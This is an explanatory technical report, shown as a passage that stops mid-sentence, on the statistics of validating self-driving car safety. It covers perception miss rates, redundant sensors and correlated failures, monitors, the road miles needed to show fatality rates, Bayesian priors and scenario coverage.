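Berk and colleagues give the example of a region where the weather is 65% sunny, 15% cloudy, 15% rainy and 5% snowy. The table uses these percentages as shares of encounters and adds invented figures for a test set and a detector.

| Weather | Share in use | Share of test set (invented) | Misses per 10,000 encounters (invented) |
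|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 65% | 80% | 1 |
| Cloud | 15% | 10% | 1 |
| Rain | 15% | 9% | 5 |
| Snow | 5% | 1% | 40 |

Weighted by the test set's weather shares, the detector's average is 1.75 misses per 10,000 encounters. The average rises to 3.55 with the weather shares in use, and snow accounts for more than half of that. But a test set of 10,000 encounters would include only 100 in snow, and the detector would have about a two-in-three chance of missing none of them. The corrected estimate would then include no misses in snow. Berk and colleagues avoid this imbalance by dividing their 19.2 million test hours according to the weather shares in use, which puts 960,000 hours in snow. They also note that these shares vary by region.

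Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe a method that estimates the failure rate for each situation separately and records how much evidence supports it. They divide the ODD into combinations of conditions, such as fog at dawn or dusk. For a situation in which the detector found r people and missed s, they calculate

> expected detection rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)
>
> uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

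With no data, the expected rate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. If the car cannot determine which situation it is in, the method divides the evidence among the possible situations by their probability. When one situation has a probability of 80% and another 20%, a miss adds 0.8 to the first situation's count and 0.2 to the second's. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs.

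Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations with known failure rates, and after 5,000 trials the estimates had converged on those rates. They then applied the method to YOLOv12, an object detector they had trained on driving images from the public dataset BDD100K. They evaluated it on the dataset's 10,000 validation images, whose labels include the weather. The table shows some of the results for detecting people.

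| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The poor result in fog barely affects the overall figure because only 22 of almost 25,000 people appear in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two people are also too few for a precise estimate. If they were independent trials, a standard 95% interval for the detection rate would run from about 8% to 45%, still well below 65%. But several of them may come from the same image, so the interval may need to be wider. The starting assumption also matters when data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues replaced the neutral assumption of 50% with 10% or 90%, the estimate for fog moved to 22% or 28%, while the estimate for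 clear days hardly changed.

Combining the estimates for each situation gave the same 65% average as pooling all images, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the combined estimate includes the uncertainty about rare situations. The two averages agree because the weights for the situations came from the same images. Weights from a real operational profile could give a different average.

Each trial behind the 65% is a person in a still image, who may be far away or almost completely hidden, so the figure does not mean that a robotaxi would overlook one pedestrian in three. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives such a person the same weight as one directly ahead. The method also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, although failures may cluster in smaller groups, such as people in dark clothing at night. Finer divisions would separate these groups, but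 ten conditions with two values each already produce 1,024 situations, many with hardly any data.

### Redundant channels

Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* that perception can meet its safety requirements only with redundant sensor hardware, though it is hard to specify how much redundancy is required. Redundancy could also reduce the amount of test data. Suppose that a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss the pedestrian in 1 encounter in 10,000, and that the car brakes if either channel detects the pedestrian. If their failures are independent, both miss the same pedestrian in 1 encounter in 100 million (10⁻⁸). Showing this directly with 95% confidence would take about 300 million encounters without a joint miss. Showing that each channel's miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes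 about 30,000 encounters without a miss by either channel, or slightly more if both bounds are to hold together with 95% confidence. However, the car will brake falsely more often, because a false detection in either channel stops it.

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz et al., 2017) proposes to make validation feasible by combining subsystems that engineers develop independently. The target is a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would take about 3 billion error-free hours to show directly. The argument requires the probability of a joint failure to be at most c times the product of the separate probabilities, where c is a constant, so the subsystems need not be perfectly independent. With two subsystems and c = 1, each may fail about once in 32,000 hours, which takes roughly 95,000 error-free hours to show. With c = 10, the testing time rises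 to 300,000 hours.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes a similar argument and estimates that a fleet of 100 vehicles could validate the separate channels in a few months. It multiplies hourly failure rates, which in effect treats any two failures in the same hour as simultaneous. A shorter unit of time would make the product far smaller, so even if the channels fail independently, the result depends on how long a failure lasts.

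The weak point is a common-cause failure, in which supposedly redundant channels fail for the same reason. Gottschalk and colleagues derive an approximation for two channels with the same small miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their errors:

> joint miss rate ≈ ρ × p + p²

Berk and colleagues explain that, when errors are rare, the correlation ρ between two channels' errors is roughly the probability that one channel fails given that the other has failed. If each channel has a miss rate of 0.0001 and the two share 1% of their misses, the joint rate is 0.01 × 0.0001 + 0.0001², or about 10⁻⁶, which is about a hundred times the rate under independence.

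The argument with the constant c also weakens if the subsystems have a fixed share of their failures in common. If two subsystems each fail once in 100,000 hours and share 1% of their failures, they fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target rate of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. The corresponding c is about 1,000, and if the share stays at 1%, c rises as the subsystems become more reliable.

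Perception channels can fail together from a common cause. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes calibration faults that shift the sensors' positions relative to each other while every sensor still appears to work normally. Software can delay or freeze the data before the channels are combined. Two networks trained on the same labels may both miss what those labels omit.

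Two channels can fail together even without a shared defect, because some encounters are harder for both. Suppose that each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 200 in heavy rain, that heavy rain accounts for 1% of encounters, and that each channel's average miss rate is 1 in 10,000. Even if the failures in rain are independent, both channels miss the same pedestrian in at least 1 encounter in 4 million, whereas multiplying the average miss rates gives 1 in 100 million.

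### The evidence against assuming independence

The classic experiment concerns conventional software. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from the same specification, then ran a million tests on each version. The individual versions were very reliable, but more than one of them failed in 1,255 of the tests, far more often than if the separately written versions had failed independently.

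Gottschalk and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters or simple photographs and measured the correlation between their errors. For letters, the correlation was 0.71 when both networks learned from the same data and 0.58 when they learned from separate data. For photographs, the values were about 0.74 and 0.65. Using different network designs hardly changed the correlation. A training method that penalised shared errors reduced it to below 0.3 for letters, but at the method's most extreme setting, average accuracy also fell from over 91% to about 72%. Giving five networks different views of three-dimensional digits worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25.

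These networks solved toy problems and made many errors, so the numbers do not apply to cameras and lidar. The experiments do show that training networks separately is no evidence that their errors are independent. Even the lowest correlations measured would reduce the amount of test data needed by at most a factor of ten.

Berk and colleagues calculated how much the test effort depends on the correlation. In their hypothetical system, three identical sensors vote, and perception fails if at least two are wrong. The target is one failure in 10 million hours.

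| Correlation between sensor errors | Error-free test hours needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 5,900 |
| 1 | 19.2 million |

The increase from 40 to 5,900 hours comes from a correlation too small for most tests to detect. In the example with two channels, showing that they share fewer than 1% of their misses would take 300 misses by one channel, none of them shared by the other. At one miss per 10,000 encounters, that is 3 million encounters. Showing that the share is as low as independence implies, 1 in 10,000, would take 30,000 misses, or 300 million encounters, as many as the direct test. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude more generally that proving a sufficiently low correlation takes about as much data as redundancy was supposed to save.

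Radar, lidar and cameras work on different physical principles. Darkness, for example, is a problem for a camera but not for lidar, which supplies its own light. This is a good reason to expect their errors to be less correlated than those of two image networks, but it does not show how large the correlation is, which the calculation requires. Some designs add a channel that does not rely on learning. The fallback path of Aslam and colleagues groups lidar points into clusters and classifies them with fixed rules about size and shape. It should avoid errors that come from the training data, but a lidar fault could still affect both this path and the main one.

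Redundancy also improves safety, though it does not fully prove that the system is safe. If the two channels have 1% of their misses in common, together they miss a hundred times fewer pedestrians than either does alone. That improvement is worth having, as long as the risk calculation does not use 10⁻⁸.

### Confidence scores, prediction ranges and monitors

Developers can also use the perception system's own estimates of how reliable its output is. A detector usually gives each detected object a confidence score. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the detections are correct, so 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Developers can check and adjust the calibration on labelled data.

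Calibration holds only on average. A calibrated detector can be right more often than its scores suggest by day and less often at night. Calibration also does not cover a pedestrian the detector misses, because there is no score to calibrate. Under distribution shift, when the data encountered in use differ from the test data, the scores may no longer be calibrated even on average. For example, a score of 0.9 may correspond to 90% correct detections in clear weather but 60% in fog, and the score itself does not indicate the change.

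Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single answer and guarantees a minimum probability that the range contains the true value. Suppose developers measure how far a detector misplaced the pedestrian in each of 999 labelled encounters not used for training, and the 990th smallest error is 1.2 metres. If the next encounter comes from the same source, the pedestrian will be within 1.2 metres of the reported position with a probability of at least 99%. This guarantee holds however the network works, and requires only that the old and new encounters are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

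This guarantee also holds only on average across all encounters. If a tenth of encounters take place at night, the range could be right every time by day and only 90% of the time at night, and still be right 99% of the time overall. Guaranteeing a very low error rate again takes a lot of data. A finite range with a guaranteed error rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration encounters.

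When conditions change, exchangeability no longer holds. If 5% of encounters are of a new kind for which the range always fails, coverage drops from 99% to about 94%. Developers can restore the guarantee by reweighting the calibration data, but only if they know how much more or less common each kind of encounter has become and the data include every kind.

An out-of-distribution monitor checks for inputs that differ from the training data. Aslam and colleagues use one to switch from learned perception to the rule-based fallback when the monitor finds an unfamiliar object. A separate monitor compares several learned models and excludes any that deviate too far from the others. Either monitor can also trigger recording of the event for later training.

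Developers can set the false alarm rate of such a monitor on familiar data, and the rate holds as long as the data stay familiar. The rate has to be very low because a monitor that checks ten images per second makes 36,000 checks per hour. Even one false alarm in 10,000 checks would interrupt the drive three or four times an hour. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces the interruptions, but the monitor then misses more unfamiliar objects.

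No corresponding guarantee exists for the share of unfamiliar objects that the monitor will catch, because that depends on what they look like. A test with known anomalies measures performance only on those anomalies. A detector can also miss an ordinary pedestrian in an ordinary street without any alarm, because the monitor detects unfamiliar inputs rather than errors. In a risk calculation, the monitor therefore counts as another redundant channel. If it catches 90% of dangerous misses, it reduces the rate of uncaught ones by a factor of ten, but developers have to demonstrate the 90% on misses like those that occur in use.

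### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which do not describe in detail how to develop a learned component. Developers have to derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and choose design measures, such as redundancy or monitoring, that help to meet them. They also have to manage data as carefully as software, which includes specifying what a dataset should cover and checking its labels. To complete the evidence, they test the system, analyze how errors arise and monitor the system after release. They then have to explain in an assurance argument why all this is sufficient.

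The specification does not set a maximum miss rate or prescribe one statistical method. A developer who reports that a detector finds 99% of pedestrians still has to justify the choice of test data, show how errors in individual frames lead to missed encounters, and defend any assumption that two channels fail independently.

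## How many miles of driving would show that fatal failures are rare?

Driving on public roads tests perception, planning and braking together, so nobody has to work out which perception errors would lead to a crash. But deaths on the road are rare, so even a car several times as dangerous as a human driver can cover millions of miles without killing anyone.

### Driving without a death

Suppose that every mile carries the same small probability p of a death and that miles are independent. The 3/n rule then applies to miles as it did to encounters. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n, or more exactly 2.996/n. For a fleet that has driven 30 million miles without a death, the bound is about 10 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about nine times the US average.

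In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 2.996, the factor for 95% confidence when no deaths occur, by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of at the time, would need 12.5 years to cover this distance if it drove day and night at an average of 25 mph.

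Newer national figures barely change the result. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for 2025. For the first half of 2026, FOX 9's *Minnesota traffic deaths rise in first half of 2026* (2026) reports the agency's estimate as 1.02, and the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026) gives 1.12.

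| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| US, first half of 2026 (NHTSA) | 1.02 | 294 million |
| US, first half of 2026 (NSC) | 1.12 | 267 million |
| Minnesota, first half of 2026 | 0.62 | 483 million |

The choice of place matters much more than the year. The rule also treats deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people. If the average fatal crash killed 1.1 people, 1.09 deaths would correspond to 0.99 fatal crashes, and the required distance would rise from 275 to 302 million miles.

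A car that is safer than the average human driver can easily fail this test. If it is twice as safe, it has only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and if it is ten times as safe, it has a 74% chance. A death during the test is therefore weak evidence that the car is less safe than the average human driver.

### Measuring the rate, or an improvement

To estimate the rate itself, rather than only an upper limit on it, a fleet has to record enough deaths for chance variation to average out. With x deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 deaths, from (1.96/0.2)². At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

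People quote both 5 billion and 11 billion miles as the distance needed to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers. Both numbers appear in the RAND report and in the journal edition, which Kalra and Paddock (2016) published later that year under the same title. They differ in statistical power, which is the chance that the test detects a real improvement. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the safer car about 43. The test would detect this difference only half the time, because random variation could easily hide it. Raising the power to 80% takes 11 billion miles. If the car were only 5% safer, the distance would be 215 billion miles.

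| What the fleet has to show (95% confidence) | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the human rate (80% power) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

These figures assume that the fatality rate for human drivers is known exactly and constant, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The journal edition adds that developers will change the car during years of testing, so results from the early miles may not apply to the later car.

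Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure, but inferring a death rate from them requires an assumption about how they relate to deaths. Disengagements, when a test driver takes over or the system hands back control, are more common still. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and Flynn fitted reliability models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found the models useful for planning tests. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues advise against using trends in disengagements to judge safety. Test drivers sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes overlook a danger, and they may pay less attention as the system improves. Even if disengagements have been falling, the latest update may have made the car worse.

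### After one death, or three

When deaths do occur, the bound is the rate at which so few deaths would have had only a 5% chance. With k deaths, and m standing for p × n, the condition is

> e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ/k!) = 0.05

For one death, m is 4.74, so the bound rises from 3/n to 4.74/n. For three deaths it is 7.75/n.

| Deaths | Observed rate in 275 million miles | 95% upper bound in 275 million miles | Miles needed for a bound of 1.09 |
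|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.73 | 435 million |
| 2 | 0.73 | 2.29 | 578 million |
| 3 | 1.09 | 2.82 | 711 million |

After three deaths in 275 million miles, the observed death rate per mile equals the average for human drivers, but the true rate could still plausibly be more than two and a half times as high.

A company whose fleet causes one death in the first 275 million miles may want to continue to 435 million, but that second chance makes the test easier to pass. A fleet exactly as deadly as the average human driver has a 5% chance of causing no deaths in 275 million miles, and another 2.6% chance of causing one death by then and none in the next 160 million. It therefore passes 7.6% of the time, so the company can no longer claim 95% confidence unless it planned for the extension and made the test longer.

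### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the failure rates required of the most critical software. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operational life of an aircraft type. This translates into a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing this would take 3 billion failure-free hours, equivalent to 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for 342 years. Software could be far worse than required and still pass any test that a manufacturer could afford. Engineers also could not prove that complex software was free of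 faults.

Western aviation regulators responded by accepting evidence that software developers followed demanding practices, instead of asking for statistical proof. The British nuclear regulator asks for both good development practice and independent checks, including statistical tests. Statistical testing is practical there because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so a single layer usually doesn't need an extremely low failure rate. Neither solution transfers easily to learned perception. The established practices were designed for conventional software, and combining several layers helps only to the extent that they fail independently.

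Matching human drivers is a less strict target than the aviation rule. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or 270 times the aviation limit. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis, each driving ten hours a day at that speed, would cover about 275 million miles in a year, so a large operator could drive the required distance. But a fleet of this size is already a commercial service, and the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. If the cars turned out to be three times as deadly as human drivers, about nine people would die over that distance. Stricter targets remain out of reach of any test before release, since demonstrating a rate one hundredth of the human one would take 27.5 billion death-free miles.

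### What a prior adds

Before road testing begins, developers have tested components, run simulations and driven the car on closed tracks. A Bayesian calculation can express what they learned as a prior distribution, then update it with the road test results to give the posterior distribution.

With few or no deaths in the data, the prior can decide the result. Suppose an analyst chooses an exponential distribution with an average of one death per 200 million miles, mainly because it makes the mathematics easy. After n death-free miles, the probability that the true rate exceeds p is

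> e^(−p × (200 million + n))

The prior is equivalent to 200 million death-free miles that nobody drove, so the fleet now needs only 75 million miles to show with 95% probability that it matches human drivers.

Supposedly neutral priors have the same problem. A uniform prior treats every death probability per mile between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and it again requires 275 million miles. Taken literally, it means being 99% sure that the car will kill someone more often than once every 100 miles, which no developer who puts a car on the road can believe. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, reduces the distance to 176 million miles, a difference of about 100 million miles that comes entirely from the choice of mathematical convention.

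### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a few beliefs that they can defend, rather than a complete prior. The method then finds the prior that fits these beliefs and gives the lowest confidence in the car's safety. If that confidence is high enough, every other prior that fits the beliefs supports the same conclusion.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the developers aim for a death rate one hundredth of the human rate, or 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles, and are 90% sure that they have achieved it. They are certain that the rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since a tyre or an engine can fail even if the driving system is perfect. They want to show with 95% probability that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

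If the fleet has caused no deaths, the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal, which is the worst rate that this belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind of bad car to expose by driving. With g for the goal and h for the human rate, the posterior confidence is

> 0.9 × e^(−g × n) / (0.9 × e^(−g × n) + 0.1 × e^(−h × n))

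A car at the goal would have a 99.2% chance of driving 69 million miles without causing a death, and a car just above the human rate would have a 47% chance. Multiplying these chances by the prior beliefs gives 0.893 and 0.047. The first is 95% of their sum, so 69 million miles without a death are enough. This is a quarter of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated.

The saving depends on the developers' initial belief.

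| Belief before the test that the car has reached the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Developers who are already 95% sure do not have to drive at all. For developers who start out 90% sure, the 69 million miles raise confidence only to 95%, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from the initial belief. The method makes this dependence visible, which is an advantage over using a distribution chosen for convenience, but it cannot justify the initial belief.

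Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief that a system is safe enough on experience, using the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be this safe over long operation. No such record exists for automated driving, because no driverless fleet has driven far enough to confirm a rate of one death in 9 billion miles. They also suggest that a simple safety subsystem without machine learning could support a strong belief, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. But Bishop and colleagues warn that nobody can estimate how effective a safety monitor is without considering the particular vehicle it monitors. Even a perfectly verified emergency brake is of little use if the monitor misses the same situations that confuse the main system.

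After a death, the theorem requires about 1.6 billion miles instead of 69 million for the same beliefs. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% at the lowest conceivable rate, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, instead of at the goal. A death is almost impossible at that rate, so it counts heavily against the idea that the car is a good one. If the lowest conceivable rate were 10⁻¹², the distance would fall to about 920 million miles, although the choice of this rate made no difference before the death. The 1.6 billion miles are arguably too pessimistic, because a developer who hopes for one death in 9 billion miles rarely believes that the car might achieve one in a quadrillion. The developer could reduce the distance by stating a further belief about how the good rates are distributed, if they can justify it.

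Zhao and colleagues show that the prior that gives the least confidence in a bound on the death rate can still make the expected death rate look too low. An insurer who needs the expected number of deaths therefore has to search for a different prior.

### Confidence from past safe operation

Bishop and colleagues propose a more modest goal than proving a death rate for the car's whole life. A company estimates the chance that its fleet will get through the next stretch of operation without a mishap, which may mean a death, any crash or even a near miss. If the risk is acceptable, the company operates for that long. Each stretch without a mishap then justifies a longer one. Bishop and colleagues use the term "confidence horizon" for the distance or time over which the risk stays below the accepted limit.

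The idea works because the worst possibilities are the quickest to rule out. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of new airliner models have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². The risk on a new model's first flight is then about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the bad models. A bad model would be very unlikely to complete 500 flights without an accident, so after 500 accident-free flights the risk on the next one falls to about 7 in a million.

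A conservative version assumes as little as possible about the bad cases. Suppose that a company is 90% sure that its cars will practically never cause a mishap and has no idea how bad they are otherwise. If a bad car has a chance s of getting through the distance already driven, the chance of a mishap over the same distance again is

> 0.1 × s × (1 − s) / (0.9 + 0.1 × s)

A very dangerous car would probably have had a mishap already, and a nearly safe car is unlikely to have one soon. The worst case lies between them, at s = 0.49, where the chance of a mishap is 2.6%. The same reasoning gives limits for other distances.

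| Further distance | Chance of a mishap, at most |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the distance already driven | 0.4% |
| The same distance again | 2.6% |
| Ten times the distance | 7.3% |
| Any distance | 10% |

After 1,000 miles without a mishap, this company could accept another 100 miles at a risk of at most 0.4%, and after 10 million miles it could accept another million at the same risk. Bishop and colleagues stress that a given number of miles takes less time to drive as the fleet grows. If the fleet took a year to drive the first 10 million miles, a fleet twice as large will drive the next 10 million in six months. The company can therefore control its risk by limiting how many cars it adds.

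Showing that a car is unlikely to kill anyone in its next period of driving is easier than showing that its death rate is low, but it is weaker evidence of safety. Over a million miles, a car that causes deaths at the average rate for human drivers has about a 1% chance of killing someone, and a car three times as deadly has about a 3% chance. A regulator who accepts a 3% risk for each early stage could therefore be allowing a car much more dangerous than a human driver. That may be reasonable for a small pilot, which puts few people at risk, but meeting that limit doesn't show that the car is safe enough for general use.

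The method also depends on the initial belief. If the company is only 50% sure that its cars practically never cause a mishap, the limit for driving the same distance again rises from 2.6% to 17%. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which assessments made before operation were badly wrong. Both had gone through approval processes far more established than any for driverless cars.

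A further assumption is that mishaps are independent and equally likely on every trip or mile. Bishop and colleagues consider this a tolerable approximation when mishaps are rare, but it can be badly wrong for a fleet with shared software. If the perception system works poorly in the first snowfall of the winter, every car in the city has the same problem on the same evening, and millions of dry miles will not have revealed it. Such shared problems become more likely as a fleet grows, because companies usually add new districts, hours and weather, and also update the software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to outcomes that may depend on each other, so an assessor can at least check how much a claim relies on independence.

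The records also have to be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either lets the car continue or intervenes. In one example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only the total of four errors, an assessor can't tell how many were missed dangers. The paper shows that treating such a log cautiously can still lead to dangerously optimistic claims. Even a detailed log requires judgement, because after the monitor brakes, someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't.

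## How can testers know whether they have covered the situations a vehicle will meet?

Most miles on the road repeat situations that a car has already handled thousands of times. To avoid this repetition, testers can use scenario-based testing. They list the situations that can occur in the operational design domain (ODD), estimate how often each occurs, and test the car in each of them on a track or in simulation. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), these tests can in principle replace some of the billions of test miles, provided the car performs properly in every scenario possible within the ODD. Testers therefore need to know how much is missing from their list.

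### From the ODD to a single test run

ISO 34503 provides a standard vocabulary for describing an ODD. It sorts operating conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic), and divides each into finer attributes. A manufacturer can then state which values of each attribute the ODD includes, for example motorways but not roundabouts. A companion standard, ISO 34504, lists matching tags for scenarios, so testers can search a database for every scenario in rain.

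ISO 34503 also has a term for the conditions a car actually encounters, the target operational domain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) points out that the car has to be safe in all of these conditions, including any that its designers left out of the operational design domain (ODD).

PEGASUS, a German research project on testing automated motorway driving, described scenarios at three levels of precision.

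| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional scenario | Words | A car cuts in ahead of the automated car on a motorway |
| Logical scenario | Parameter ranges | Own speed 80 to 130 km/h, other car's speed 60 to 130 km/h, gap 5 to 60 m |
| Concrete scenario | One value per parameter | Own speed 110 km/h, other car's speed 90 km/h, gap 20 m |

Only a concrete scenario can be run as a test. The number of logical scenarios may be finite, as in the approach in Hungar's *Scenario Space Exploration with Guaranteed Criticality Coverage*, but each contains a vast number of concrete ones. Suppose that a cut-in has ten parameters and testers try ten values of each, which makes 10¹⁰ combinations. If 1,000 computers each simulate one combination per second, they need 116 days to test this one logical scenario on one version of the software. Adding five more parameters for weather, light and surrounding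 traffic, also with ten values each, raises the time to about 32,000 years.

Even this grid can miss failures. Ten evenly spaced values for a gap of 5 to 60 metres are about 6 metres apart, so the tests would miss a failure that occurs only at gaps of 19 to 22 metres. Testers therefore have to sample the combinations or search for the dangerous ones.

### Where scenarios come from and how often they occur

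Recorded traffic provides both scenarios and their frequencies. De Gelder and colleagues used highD, a public dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles as the automated car and had software search its surroundings for ten categories of scenario. The software found 2,992 cut-ins, or roughly one every 13 km, and 819 merges into an occupied lane, or roughly one every 49 km. *scenario.center* (2024) describes a similar database for city traffic, which also converts the scenarios into a format that simulators can run. Such counts apply to the places and conditions in the recordings, so drone footage of motorways won't provide much evidence about driving in dense fog.

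Crash databases contain the dangerous situations that ordinary recordings lack, but they do not directly give exposure, which is how often drivers encounter a situation per mile. The number of crashes per mile is the exposure multiplied by the probability that a human driver crashes in that situation. Suppose a database shows one crash after a cut-in per 100 million miles. Drivers encounter a cut-in every 10 miles if they crash in one out of 10 million, but every mile if they crash in one out of 100 million. Crash databases also contain little about situations that people handle easily but software may not, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

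Experts can think of situations that no one has recorded, but then they need other sources for how often those situations occur. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) mentions maps, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. These statistics are hard to combine because the conditions depend on each other, a problem that *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) also raises. If fog and ice each occur in 1% of driving hours, multiplying the two shares gives 0.01% for both together. But if a fifth of foggy hours are also icy, the true share is 0.2%, twenty times as high.

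Models can generate more scenarios. A statistical model fitted to recorded traffic produces new combinations of speeds and gaps, but their frequencies are only as reliable as the recordings. A language model can produce scenarios such as a child chasing a ball between parked cars, but its output isn't evidence of how often they happen.

A recorded drive is not always a useful test. In an example from *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019), a car changes lanes into a gap and gets too close to another vehicle. A later version of the software keeps a larger distance and does not enter the gap, so the recording no longer tests a lane change. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt conclude that replaying recorded drives is generally equivalent to random testing, and that every new system needs its own test cases.

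### What a coverage percentage means

Coverage of the ODD's attributes is the easiest kind to define. De Gelder and colleagues pair every tag with every scenario category and require n examples of each pair:

> tag coverage = average over all pairs of (number of examples, counted up to n) / n

With 18 tags and 10 categories, highD reached 100% coverage for n = 10. The counts imply that coverage drops to about 97% for n = 100, because some pairs are rare. For instance, there were only 12 cases in which a nearby vehicle moved to the right while the automated car changed lanes with another vehicle behind it.

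The 100% refers only to the 18 tags, which describe the types, positions and movements of vehicles, but not rain, darkness or pedestrians. The measure also does not check combinations of tags. Even if tags for rain and darkness were added, a database with some scenarios in rain and others at night could reach full coverage without including a rainy night.

Testers can also check whether the scenario categories account for everything in the recorded driving. In highD, about 75% of all moments belonged to at least one of the ten categories. In the rest, either no other vehicle was present or none was doing anything the categories describe. Adding a category for driving without a vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%. De Gelder and colleagues warn that two useless categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also raise it to 100%. The percentage also rises when software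 detects scenarios that did not occur.

Coverage can also be measured by checking which nearby vehicles play a main part in at least one scenario. In one study, every vehicle up to 10 metres ahead in the same lane did, but vehicles two lanes away never did, because no scenario category included them. Adding categories to close such gaps makes it harder to collect enough examples of each one, so tag coverage tends to fall.

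Testers can divide each parameter's range into intervals and count how many they have tested. They can easily test every interval of each parameter but cannot test every combination, so a common compromise is to test every pair of intervals from two different parameters. With ten parameters of ten intervals each, there are 4,500 pairs, and a single run covers 45 of them. A few hundred well-chosen runs can cover all the pairs, but they may miss a failure that requires a wet road, low sun and a short gap at the same time.

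A test suite can also include every condition but in the wrong proportions. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* compares the mix of conditions in a test suite with the estimated mix in the target operational domain. A close match helps testers estimate an average failure rate, but a suite that matches ordinary traffic will contain very few dangerous situations.

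### Coverage weighted by risk

RISC (Risk-Informed Slice Coverage) is a protocol for spending a limited test budget on the conditions that engineers consider most dangerous. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, starts with a list of "risk slices", such as night scenes or pedestrians near vehicles, which a language model can help to compile. Engineers write a rule for each slice so that software can tag the matching images, and give the slice a weight:

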